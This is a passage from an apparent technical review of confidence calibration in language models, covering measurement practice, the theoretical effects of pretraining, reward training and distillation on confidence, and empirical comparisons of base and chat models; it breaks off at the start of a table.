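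In their checklist, Kim and Kang ask researchers to report the prompt and decoding settings that produced the answer, the full text that preceded the answer when they measured its probability, and how they combined token probabilities. They also ask for the grading rule, the ECE estimator and its bins, and a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside ECE. If the model rated a supplied answer, researchers should report that answer's source and exact wording.

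All of this should stay the same before and after training, but prompts are hard to keep the same when one version is a base model. Chat models are trained to use a special message format that many base models were never trained on. Zhang and colleagues gave base models two worked examples and gave chat models formatting instructions instead, so some of the differences they found could come from the prompts. A fairer design would use the same examples and wording for both versions, then repeat the test with the chat format to see whether the conclusion holds.

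Replies without a readable confidence can also distort the comparison. If a base model states a readable confidence for 15% of the questions and its chat version does so for all of them, the two averages cover different sets of questions. Researchers can limit the comparison to questions where both versions gave usable replies, and report how many questions they dropped. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) counts unreadable confidence as a separate type of failure and excludes prompt variants that produce too many such replies.

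Training usually changes a model's answers as well as its confidence. Having each version rate its own answers shows what a user would experience, but it mixes a change in confidence with a change in ability. If a model has a confidence of 0.9 in every answer and training raises its accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8, ECE falls from 0.4 to 0.1 although its confidence has not changed. A study should therefore report accuracy and mean confidence separately. It can also compare the versions on questions that both got right or both got wrong. This removes the difference in accuracy but leaves out the questions on which training made the most difference.

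Scoring the same fixed answers with both versions also removes that problem, but at least one version then scores text it did not generate, which can itself lower token confidence. Multiple choice is the easiest format for this test because both versions can score the same letters. If the comparison includes semantic confidence, the sampling temperature and the number of samples must also match.

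The two versions answer the same questions, so their errors are related and the statistics should account for this. Kim and Kang use a paired bootstrap. They draw a random sample of the answers with replacement, recompute every score on that sample, and repeat this 10,000 times to get an interval for the difference. To compare a model before and after training, the same method would resample questions and recompute both versions' scores each time. If the interval includes zero, the data do not show that training changed the score.

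## Theory: what each training objective does to confidence

For each training objective, we can derive the distribution over answers that would score best and compare it with a calibrated one to predict how the objective affects confidence. These predictions describe tendencies, because real training stops before the optimum and networks can't represent every distribution. Some also rest on unproven steps.

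### Pretraining and the cost of miscalibration

A model that matched the true distribution of text perfectly would have the lowest possible loss, but no real model matches it perfectly. Calibration is a much weaker condition, and Nakkiran and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining can produce it. They argue that this includes calibration over the meanings of whole answers, even though the pretraining loss only scores tokens.

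Suppose a base model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on a group of questions, but its most probable answer is right on only 60% of them. A simple change would lower its loss. On each of these questions, multiply the probability of every string that expresses the top answer by the same factor, $e^{\tau}$, and rescale all the probabilities so that they again add up to one. With $c$ for the confidence and $a$ for the accuracy, the average loss changes by

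$$\log(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}) - \tau a$$

The slope of this expression at $\tau = 0$ is $c - a$, so if confidence $c$ is above accuracy $a$, a slightly negative $\tau$ lowers the loss. When confidence is 0.7 and accuracy is 0.6, the best value is about −0.44, which brings confidence down to exactly 0.6 and lowers the loss by about 0.023 per question. If $c$ equals $a$, no value of $\tau$ lowers the loss.

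Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that, for any way of grouping strings into answers, a model's confidence in its top answer is perfectly calibrated if and only if no change of this kind lowers its loss. They also prove that a model is nearly calibrated if and only if such changes could lower its loss only slightly.

The next step in the argument is the assumption, taken from Błasiok and colleagues (2023), that pretraining has already made any change that would lower the loss and is easy for the model to learn. A later theorem by Błasiok and colleagues partly supports this assumption. If small networks can represent a set of changes, then minimizing the loss over slightly larger networks yields a model that those changes can barely improve. The theorem does not show that the usual training procedure finds such a model.

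It remains to show that the change is easy to learn. A language model can't adjust the probability of a whole answer directly, because it only sets the probability of the next token. To make "Paris" less likely as the final answer, it has to start with the first token, before it has settled on a wording. Let $g$ be the probability that the response will end up giving the top answer if the model writes a certain token next. The model makes the change by multiplying that token's probability by

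$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g$$

and then rescaling. With $\tau = -0.44$, the factor is 0.64 for the token "Paris", which settles the answer ($g = 1$), and 1 for "Lyon", which rules it out ($g = 0$). For "The", which leaves the chance at 0.7, it is 0.75. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the new token probabilities from the old ones and these running forecasts. This shows that the change is easy to represent if the model has the forecasts, but not that training would find it.

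| Step of the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| Calibration is equivalent to the absence of loss-lowering changes of this kind | Proved |
| Pretraining has already made every loss-lowering change that is easy to learn | Assumed, with partial support from a theorem |
| The change is easy to learn if the model can forecast its own answer | Proved for representation, not for learning |

The whole chain is therefore a conjecture. It requires the model to predict which answer it will give, but not whether that answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues propose a test that needs no correct answers. They train a small add-on to the network to output, from the question alone, the distribution of answers that the model would produce. If the add-on learns this easily, the model should be calibrated. This leads to three predictions:

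- Base models should be semantically calibrated when they answer directly, in a few words or a sentence.
- Post-training with RLHF, DPO or RLVR can break this calibration, because none of these methods trains the model with the pretraining loss.
- Reasoning in writing before the answer can also break it, even in a base model. Before working through a long calculation, a model usually can't predict the result.

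The second and third predictions are only that the reason to expect calibration disappears. A model could still be calibrated, and a miscalibrated one could be either overconfident or underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations, and the results largely fit all three predictions.

Supervised fine-tuning normally uses the same loss as pretraining, so the argument extends to it. The model is then calibrated to the fine-tuning examples, just as a pretrained model is calibrated to its training text, including the text's misconceptions. The theory applies only when test questions resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues note that TruthfulQA doesn't meet this condition, so miscalibration on it would be consistent with their theory. The theory also covers only the probability of the top answer. Calibrating the probabilities of all possible answers at once would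 involve too many kinds of change for a model to learn.

Image classifiers usually train on a loss similar to that of language models, yet some of them, including networks that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017, are severely overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when training stops. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, while developers of classifiers often continue as long as the error rate falls, even if the held-out loss rises. If this is right, calibration depends on how developers train a model as well as on the loss.

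### The optimum of reward training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback balances reward against distance from the starting model, and this objective has an exact solution. Fix a question and treat the probability $\pi(y)$ of each possible response $y$ as a free variable. Adding a multiplier $\lambda$ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y) R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)} + \lambda\Big(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1\Big)$$

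At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ is zero:

$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$, with $Z$ as the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) give this derivation in full in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. The formula is much older. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that it is the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, and that Ziebart derived a version for reinforcement learning in 2010. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, rewrites the objective as $\beta\,(\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*))$, which is highest only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. DPO has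 the same optimum in theory, because its loss is derived from the formula for $\pi^*$.

For two answers A and B, the formula gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(B)}\; e^{(R(A) - R(B))/\beta}$$

The exponential can harm calibration. Suppose a model can't tell apart a group of questions, and the right answer is A for 60% of them and B for the other 40%. The starting model is calibrated, so it gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. A checker marks each answer 1 or 0, but the model responds in the same way to every question, so only the average rewards matter, which are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. With $\beta = 0.1$, training raises the ratio of A's probability to B's from 1.5 to $1.5 \times e^{2}$, or about 11, and the model then gives A a probability of 0.92 and B 0.08.

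| $\beta$ | Probability of A | How often A is right | Overconfidence gap for A | Accuracy of a sampled answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.60 | +0.05 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.60 | +0.32 | 0.58 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.60 | +0.39 | 0.60 |

The model has learned nothing new about the questions, and its top answer is still right 60% of the time. Its reward rises only because it gives that answer more often. This is the best strategy for a model that has to give one answer, but the answer's probability no longer indicates how often it is right.

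The same shift can improve calibration where the starting model was not confident enough. If A is right on every question in the group, its average reward is 1 and B's is 0. At $\beta = 0.1$, A's probability then rises from 0.6 to more than 0.999, close to its accuracy of 100%. The formula predicts overconfidence on questions where the model's information does not determine the answer, so the effect on a benchmark depends on how many such questions it contains. In RLHF, the reward is a score from a model of human preferences, and differences between scores need not match differences in accuracy.

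The value of $\beta$ also means different things for different models. With rewards of 0 and 1, Dymetman shows that the optimal model's chance of a correct response on a given question is

$$\mu = \frac{A_1 e^{1/\beta}}{(1 - A_1) + A_1 e^{1/\beta}}$$

where $A_1$ is the starting model's chance. To reach 90%, a model that starts at 10% needs a $\beta$ of about 0.23, and one that starts at 50% needs about 0.45. Two models trained with the same $\beta$ can therefore move very different distances from their starting points, which complicates comparisons of how much training changed their confidence.

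Some recent RLVR methods drop the penalty. Nicolicioiu and colleagues still consider the formula a reasonable description of these methods, because training rarely runs to convergence and the result usually stays fairly close to the starting model.

### Does the objective force collapse onto one response?

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim. According to its proposition on "mode collapse", when reward training has no penalty and no term that encourages variety, every optimal solution gives a single correct response a probability of 1. If this were true, the objective alone would produce extreme confidence.

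The proof treats the problem as a linear program that maximizes the total probability of the correct responses. The possible distributions form a simplex, a many-dimensional version of a triangle, and each corner puts all the probability on one response. A linear function on a simplex always reaches its maximum at some corner, and here that corner must put all the probability on a correct response.

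This shows that a single-response optimum exists, but not that every optimum has that form. If two responses are correct, giving each a probability of 0.5 earns an average reward of 1, the same as giving all the probability to one of them. In the detailed proof in their appendix, Ma and colleagues also find that any distribution over correct responses is optimal, and they conclude only that an optimum at a corner puts all the probability on one response. Dymetman describes the objective as completely flat across all distributions that contain only correct responses.

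As the penalty $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimal distribution approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the starting model restricted to correct responses. This preserves variety among the correct responses. If two correct responses start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and wrong ones have the remaining 0.5, the filtered model gives the correct ones 0.6 and 0.4.

The effect on confidence depends on whether the responses give the same answer. If they are two derivations of the same result, semantic confidence is 1 whether the model uses both or only one, while the probability of a particular derivation can be anything from 0 to 1. In the group of questions where A is right 60% of the time, A has a higher average reward than B, so without a penalty the only optimum gives A all the probability. The objective can therefore explain extreme confidence in a guess, but not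 the loss of variety among equally correct responses.

A small calculation suggests how training could cause that loss. It uses the two correct responses with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and assumes that the model has a separate logit for each response. Following the gradient of the average reward $\bar R$ changes each logit in proportion to $\pi(y)(R(y) - \bar R)$. The average reward is 0.5, so the first correct response gets +0.15, the second +0.10 and the wrong ones −0.25 in total. The more probable correct response gains more only because the model samples it more often. Repeated updates widen the gap between the two correct responses, even though they earn the same reward.

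Dymetman adds a second explanation, based on what a network can represent. In a small example, a model generates strings of three symbols, and a checker accepts those whose first and last symbols match. The model chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it has no access to the first symbol when it generates the third. It can still produce valid strings by repeating one symbol. At $1/\beta = 5$, the optimized model put 97% of its probability on the strings 000, 111 and 222. At $1/\beta = 10$, it put 97% on 000 alone, although the filtered model spreads its probability over nine strings. Other settings of the same model came much closer to the filtered model but produced more invalid strings, and a small $\beta$ makes validity outweigh everything else.

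Large language models can look back over the whole text, so they don't share this limitation. Dymetman argues that they still can't match the filtered model exactly in general, but describes the claim that this leads to collapse as a qualitative prediction without a formal guarantee. Gradient ascent also collapsed in a version of the example where the model could represent the filtered distribution, because of the steep early increase in validity.

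*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the average-reward objective itself causes the collapse and that a penalty only counteracts it. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. For the questions where A and B earn average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, their probabilities would also be 0.6 and 0.4, and the model would stay calibrated. For equally correct responses, the flatness that Dymetman describes suggests that the objective is not the only cause.

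Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence spreads from the training questions to new ones. It matters less on the training questions, where most answers may end up correct. A network's outputs change continuously with its input, so a model that is almost certain on one question will also be almost certain on very similar ones. But whether its answer is correct can change abruptly, for example when one number in a problem is replaced. The argument makes confident errors on new questions plausible, but it doesn't establish how far the certainty extends or how often it leads to mistakes.

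### Distillation from a teacher that has seen the answer

In self-distillation with privileged context, only the teacher sees material such as a worked solution. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) state three propositions about how this affects confidence. Here $X$ is the question, $Z$ is the privileged context and $R$ is whether the answer is right.

The first proposition compares the chance of success given the question, $\mu(X)$, with the chance given both the question and the context, $\mu_T(X, Z)$. If the context adds any information about correctness, no function of the question alone can equal $\mu_T$, and the one with the smallest average squared error is $\mu(X)$. Suppose a question comes with one of two equally likely contexts, and the chance of success is 0.9 with the first and 0.5 with the second. The best prediction for a student that sees only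 the question is 0.7, and its average squared error cannot fall below 0.04 however long it trains.

A student that learned to give 0.7 would be perfectly calibrated, so the information gap alone doesn't cause overconfidence. Zhang and colleagues argue that the usual training loss pushes the student away from this average.

The second proposition concerns how spread out the responses are. If the context carries information about the response $A$, then

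$$H(A \mid X, Z) = H(A \mid X) - I(A; Z \mid X) < H(A \mid X)$$

where $H$ is entropy and $I(A; Z \mid X)$ is the information that the context adds about the response. The teacher's distribution is therefore sharper on average than the distribution given the question alone. If the contexts give an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the teacher's average entropy is about 0.73 bits. A student that gave the answer 0.7 would have an entropy of 0.88 bits.

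This part follows from standard information theory. Zhang and colleagues also claim that training makes the student's distribution artificially sharp. They argue for this but don't prove it, and the result depends on the direction of the KL divergence.

Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher} \,\|\, \text{student})$, gives the same result as training the student to predict text sampled from the teacher. Averaged over the two contexts, it is lowest when the student's probability is the ordinary average:

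$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.70$$

Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{student} \,\|\, \text{teacher})$, is the form that Zhang and colleagues analyze. It is lowest when the student's distribution is proportional to the geometric mean of the teacher's distributions, which is the zero-penalty case of a result by Nicolicioiu and colleagues:

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.5}}{\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.5} + \sqrt{0.1 \times 0.5}} = 0.75$$

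If the answer is right 70% of the time, forward KL produces a calibrated student, while reverse KL produces one that is overconfident by 0.05. The difference grows when the teacher is nearly certain in one context. If the teacher's probability is 0.99 in one context and 0.5 in the other, the student's is 0.745 under forward KL and about 0.91 under reverse KL. This happens because reverse KL severely penalizes the student for giving probability to anything the teacher assigns almost none, even if the teacher does so in only one context.

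The third proposition assumes that developers select contexts that help, such as correct solutions, so the teacher succeeds more often than the student would on its own. The average of $\mu_T$ then exceeds $\mu$, and even a student that matches this average exactly will be overconfident. This is true but nearly restates the assumption that the contexts help. It also departs from the first proposition, where the contexts were unselected and the teacher's average chance of success equaled the student's. If selection raised the two probabilities from 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.95 and 0.85 while the student's real accuracy stayed at 0.7, forward KL would give their average, 0.90.

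Nicolicioiu and colleagues examine a further effect on variety. In their setting, the context is a correct response, often one that the model wrote itself. With a penalty weight of $\beta$, the optimal student is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{1+\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x, y')}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

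where $y'$ is the correct response in the teacher's prompt. The reward in the earlier formula has given way to a measure of how much more likely $y$ becomes after the teacher sees $y'$. Reward training at its optimum preserves the ratio between two equally correct responses. Self-distillation increases the ratio if the examples tend to support the more common one, which is likely when the examples come from the model itself.

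They illustrated this with 100 possible actions split into four equal blocks, two of which earned a reward. Reward training with any KL penalty above zero kept both rewarded blocks. Self-distillation converged on the one the starting model slightly preferred, at every penalty they tried. Their formula assumes a fixed teacher, but in most real methods the teacher changes along with the student, which could strengthen the effect.

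Zhang and colleagues treat written percentages separately from their three propositions, with a more direct argument. When the model's response ends with a line such as "Confidence: 0.85", the distillation loss covers those tokens too. The teacher is given a solution and is likely to put most of its probability on high numbers. The student then learns to write high numbers without being given the solution.

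The teacher's prompt can make this worse. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the prompt contains an expert demonstration, and the example that Zhang and colleagues print ends with "Confidence: 1.0". In self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), the prompt contains one of the model's own successful responses, and their example ends with 0.8. Some of the rise in stated confidence could therefore come from copying the number in the prompt. Developers could prevent this copying by removing or changing the number, but the effect of the solution would remain.

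### What a filter for correct answers removes

Many developers distill by ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's written responses, or traces, after discarding the wrong ones. Discarding them changes the data that the student learns to match, so this training may not preserve calibration even though it uses the same loss as pretraining.

In the earlier example, A is right on 60% of the questions, and a calibrated teacher answers A with a probability of 0.6. The developer collects one response per question and keeps the correct ones. The teacher answers A on 60% of the questions where A is right, so correct A responses make up $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$ of all responses. Correct B responses make up $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16\%$. Of the responses the developer keeps, $36/52$, or 69%, answer A. A student that matches them gives A a probability of 0.69, although A is still right only 60% of the time. If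 the student becomes the teacher for another round, this probability rises to 0.77.

The student's calibration depends on how the developer filters the responses. If the developer keeps sampling until every question has exactly one correct response, 60% of the responses answer A and the student stays calibrated. The first method gives more weight to questions where the teacher's usual guess was right, and drops many of the others.

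Filtering can also remove written doubt. Suppose a teacher answers one question ten times, stating 85% confidence in each of its seven correct answers and 40% in each of its three wrong ones. Its doubt is useful because it coincides with faulty reasoning. After filtering, the student sees only the seven responses that state 85%. It has no examples of a faulty derivation followed by a low number, so it can't learn from this data to lower its stated confidence when its own reasoning is faulty.

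Some doubt survives filtering if it depends only on the question. If a teacher states 50% on every question of a certain hard type, whether its answer is right or wrong, the correct responses that the filter keeps still state 50%. The student can learn to state 50% on similar questions, though it will see fewer examples because the filter removes half the responses. How much doubt a filter removes depends on whether the teacher was responding to the difficulty of the question or to problems in its own reasoning.

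Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that, in self-distillation, a student that learns only from successful responses picks up their assured style and uses it on questions it can't solve. Their formal result concerns the chance of success, so the claim about style is a hypothesis that experiments have to test.

### Predictions for each signal

The theories make different predictions for different signals, and some make none. In the table, "reward training" means training with a reward that depends only on the answer.

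| Signal | Pretraining | Reward training | Distillation with privileged context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic confidence | Matches accuracy for direct answers | Rises for the answer with the highest average reward | Rises when the contexts favor one answer |
| Token confidence | Matches accuracy when one token settles the answer, as in multiple choice | Rises with semantic confidence, and further if wording or reasoning becomes less varied | Moves toward the teacher's probabilities, and usually further with reverse KL |
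| P(True) | Matches accuracy if the format is familiar from training | No direct prediction | No direct prediction |
| Stated confidence | No direct prediction | No direct prediction | Moves toward the number the teacher would write |

None of the pretraining or reward results speaks directly about stated numbers. Nakkiran and colleagues explicitly leave stated confidence outside their theory.

The formula for reward training has an indirect implication. Write a response as reasoning $r$, answer $a$ and stated confidence $c$. If the reward depends only on the answer, the factor $e^{R/\beta}$ is the same for every value of $c$ and cancels out:

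$$\pi^*(c \mid x, r, a) = \pi_{\text{start}}(c \mid x, r, a)$$

At the optimum, the model would therefore state the same confidence as before after the same reasoning and answer. If it stated 60% after answering A before training, it would still state 60% and be right 60% of the time, even though its probability for A had risen to 0.92. In this idealized case, reward training would ruin the calibration of token confidence but not of stated confidence.

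Real training doesn't guarantee this, because the same weights produce the reasoning, the answer and the stated confidence, so changing one can change the others. In RLHF, the reward model's input also includes the stated confidence, so it can score some confidence levels higher than others. Some developers add a reward for accurate stated confidence, but Ma and colleagues argue that this can conflict with the reward for correct answers.

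## Base models compared with their chat versions

Developers often release a base model together with the chat model they built from it, so researchers can compare confidence before and after post-training without training anything themselves. In these comparisons, the chat version's token probabilities are usually worse calibrated. The results for stated confidence depend on which answers the model rates.

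### The first comparisons

Kadavath and colleagues tested base models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The largest models were well calibrated on MMLU, TruthfulQA and BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from many contributors. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and when the prompt included a few solved examples. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and both accuracy and calibration fell.

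In a short side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested versions of these models after RLHF. Calibration looked very poor, but raising the temperature to 2.5, which divides every logit by 2.5, largely repaired it on three sets of questions. For example, this changes probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 for two options to 0.76 and 0.24. It never changes which option ranks first. RLHF had therefore mostly exaggerated differences in probability that were already informative. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

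The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) includes calibration plots for the base and post-trained models on the same subset of MMLU. Both plots include the probabilities of all four answer letters. The base model's ECE was 0.007, and it rose to 0.074 after post-training with proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The two versions were about equally accurate on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so a loss of ability is unlikely to explain the change.

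An ECE of 0.074 is worse than it looks, because this measure includes the probabilities of all four letters. Three of them are wrong on every question, and even a very overconfident model gives most of them little probability. A model that matched the base model's 86.4% accuracy on the full MMLU and always gave one letter a probability of 1 would have an ECE of only 0.068.

### Asking chat models how sure they are

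These results suggested that post-training had damaged the token probabilities of commercial chat models, which companies often hid from users anyway. Tian and colleagues therefore tested whether asking the model to state a probability worked better. They first confirmed the damage on an open model, Llama-2-70B, whose chat version generally had worse token confidence than its base version. They then compared stated and semantic confidence in five chat models, using 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ and all of TruthfulQA.

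| ECE | Semantic confidence | Stated, one guess | Stated, best of four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1, SciQ | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, SciQ | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.405 | 0.386 | 0.231 |

When the prompt asked for one guess and its probability, stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. When the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and Tian and colleagues kept the most probable one, stated confidence had the lower ECE in 14 combinations and at least halved it in eight. They took the idea from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering did not improve calibration.

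Stated confidence kept its advantage after rescaling. The researchers fitted one temperature to each confidence signal on a fifth of the questions and tested it on the rest. On SciQ, this reduced the ECE of GPT-4's semantic confidence to 0.165 and that of its one-guess stated confidence to 0.084.

Better calibration did not always make it easier to pick out the reliable answers. On SciQ, GPT-4's AUC (the area under Tian and colleagues' accuracy curve, not AUROC) was nearly the same with semantic confidence (0.820) and the four-guess prompt (0.815). For Llama-2-70B-Chat, it dropped from 0.707 to 0.648, so the model's percentages were more realistic but less useful for deciding which answers to discard.

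Tian and colleagues found that the stated confidence of 2023 chat models was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. They did not ask any base model to state its confidence, so their results don't show whether post-training improved the calibration of stated confidence.

### Six models with and without the chat template

A chat model differs from its base version in its weights and usually also in its prompt, because developers wrap each message in a chat template that marks who is speaking. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effects of these two differences. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion). They gave MMLU questions to each base model with a plain prompt, to its chat version with the same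 prompt, and to the chat version with its template.

On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and the ECE of token confidence by 13.1 points. The template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. Most of the increase in ECE therefore came from the change in weights. The effects varied widely across the six models, as two of them illustrate.

| Model and prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
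|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 0.740 | 0.057 | 0.123 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, chat version, plain prompt | 0.786 | 0.080 | 0.141 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, chat version, template | 0.793 | 0.109 | 0.143 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.495 | 0.062 | 0.197 |
| Gemma 3 4B, chat version, plain prompt | 0.570 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Gemma 3 4B, chat version, template | 0.581 | 0.421 | 0.416 |

In each family, instruction tuning worsened calibration more in the smaller model. With the plain prompt, expected calibration error rose by 0.051 in the smaller Llama model and 0.022 in the larger one, by 0.197 and 0.074 in the two Qwen models, and by 0.322 and 0.120 in the two Gemma models.

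Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored the probabilities of all four letters, but their numbers look like scores for the chosen letter alone. With its template, Gemma 3 4B got 41.9% of the questions wrong, and its ECE and Brier score are both almost equal to that error rate. This happens when a model always gives its chosen letter a probability close to 1 and only that letter is scored. If all four letters were scored, the same behavior would produce an ECE of about 0.21. The increases in this study are therefore probably not on the same scale as the increase in OpenAI's plots.

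The test also seems to have had only 285 questions, because most of the reported accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285. With so few, even a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of around 0.06 by chance, so most of the base models may be better calibrated than their scores suggest. Chance could also explain the increase of 0.022 in Llama 3.1 70B, but not the much larger ones in Qwen3 4B and the Gemma models.

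### Confidence in an answer the model is shown

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues next asked the models directly about their confidence. They presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and measured confidence in it as P(True), as a percentage, and as one of seven phrases from "Very low" to "Very high", which they converted to evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. In the chat template, they put the answer either in the model's own message or in the user's.

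| Average ECE over six models | P(True) | Stated percentage | Stated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Chat version, plain prompt | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Chat version, answer in the model's message | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Chat version, answer in the user's message | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

With the plain prompt, instruction tuning raised the ECE of all three signals in all six models. P(True) was fairly well calibrated in the base models and became much worse, while stated confidence was already poorly calibrated before post-training.

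To get each model's stated confidence, the researchers compared the probabilities of all the allowed percentages or phrases, corrected them for how probable each reply was without the question, and took the reply that scored highest. The correction prevents short replies from being chosen because of their length, but the resulting number may differ from the one a user would see when the model writes freely.

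The last two rows of the table show that chat models were more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own. Average confidence was higher by 0.158 for P(True), 0.181 for percentages and 0.268 for words. The increase was statistically significant for every model and method, but ranged from 0.015 for percentages in Llama 3.1 70B to 0.461 for words in Qwen3 30B.

Exactly one of the four options is correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answers were in the model's message, and between about 135% and 243% when they were in the user's message.

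Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias". They suggest that a model treats an answer in its own message as evidence that it had good reason to give it. Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user, would instead have raised confidence in the user's answers. But besides the speaker, the two prompts differed in wording and structure. One asked about "your answer" after a separate turn, and the other asked about "the answer" within a single message. The models also hadn't chosen most of these answers, because the researchers inserted all four options, so the experiment measures the effect of attribution rather than of having produced the answer.

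In earlier work on base models, Kadavath and colleagues found a different difficulty with a model's own answers. Models of every size were better at sorting samples into right and wrong when the samples came from smaller models, even though the prompts did not show the source of an answer. Kadavath and colleagues suggested that a model's own samples tend to be borderline cases for that model. Both effects could occur at once in a chat model, since the answer is plausible under the model and the template labels it as the model's own.

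In the experiment, copying the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence improved calibration without retraining. It reduced average ECE by 0.098 for P(True), 0.179 for percentages and 0.261 for words, and brought the ECE for words below that of the base models.

However, the test favors this remedy. Three quarters of the answers were wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence overall will lower the ECE. A constant confidence of 70% would give an ECE of 0.45, and a constant 50% would give 0.25, though neither would distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do not report AUROC, which would show whether discrimination improved, but their scatter plots give some sign that it did. For many wrong answers, confidence was near zero when the answer came from the user and as high as 60% when it was in the model's message. In practice, though,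 the remedy would apply to answers the model chose, which are right much more often than one time in four. Lowering confidence in them by 0.2 could make some models underconfident.

The effect also occurs outside multiple choice. On grade-school math problems, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without the options, average confidence was 0.075 to 0.196 higher when the answer was in the model's message. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's commercial model, showed the same pattern on MMLU, with increases of 0.076 for P(True), 0.112 for percentages and 0.222 for words.

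### Why the verdicts on stated confidence differ

Tian and colleagues found stated confidence in chat models fairly well calibrated, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) found calibration errors of 0.5 or more. Much of this difference can come from which answers each study scored. Tian and colleagues scored only the model's preferred answer, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, when they asked for confidence, scored all four options, three of which are always wrong.

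Suppose a model chooses the right option on 80% of four-option questions. Asked about each option separately, it states 90% confidence in the one it would choose and 60% in each of the others. Its ECE is 0.10 on its chosen answers but about 0.43 on all four options, because it gives 60% to options that are right only about 7% of the time. Its total confidence per question is 270%, within the range that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues observed. The ECE on chosen answers is more relevant to a user deciding whether to trust the model's answer, while the ECE on all options matters more if the model has to check answers from other people or models.

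Tian and colleagues compared two signals within the same chat model, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the same signal before and after post-training. A chat model's stated confidence can be worse than the base model's and still be better than the chat model's own semantic confidence. The studies also used different models and question formats, and token scores in particular change with the text around the answer.

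Neither study measured how post-training changes a model's stated confidence in answers it writes itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared 30 open models and also found that stated confidence was worse calibrated in chat models, but they gave the base and chat models different prompts. The evidence that post-training harms the calibration of stated confidence is therefore stronger when models judge supplied options than when they judge their own answers.

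### Semantic confidence by answer style and type of training

Nakkiran and colleagues ran the largest comparison of semantic confidence, using base and chat models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from several families. They tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Every prompt contained five solved examples, which showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or, for mathematics only, after step-by-step reasoning. They drew 50 responses per question and measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

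| Model and answer style | Semantic calibration |
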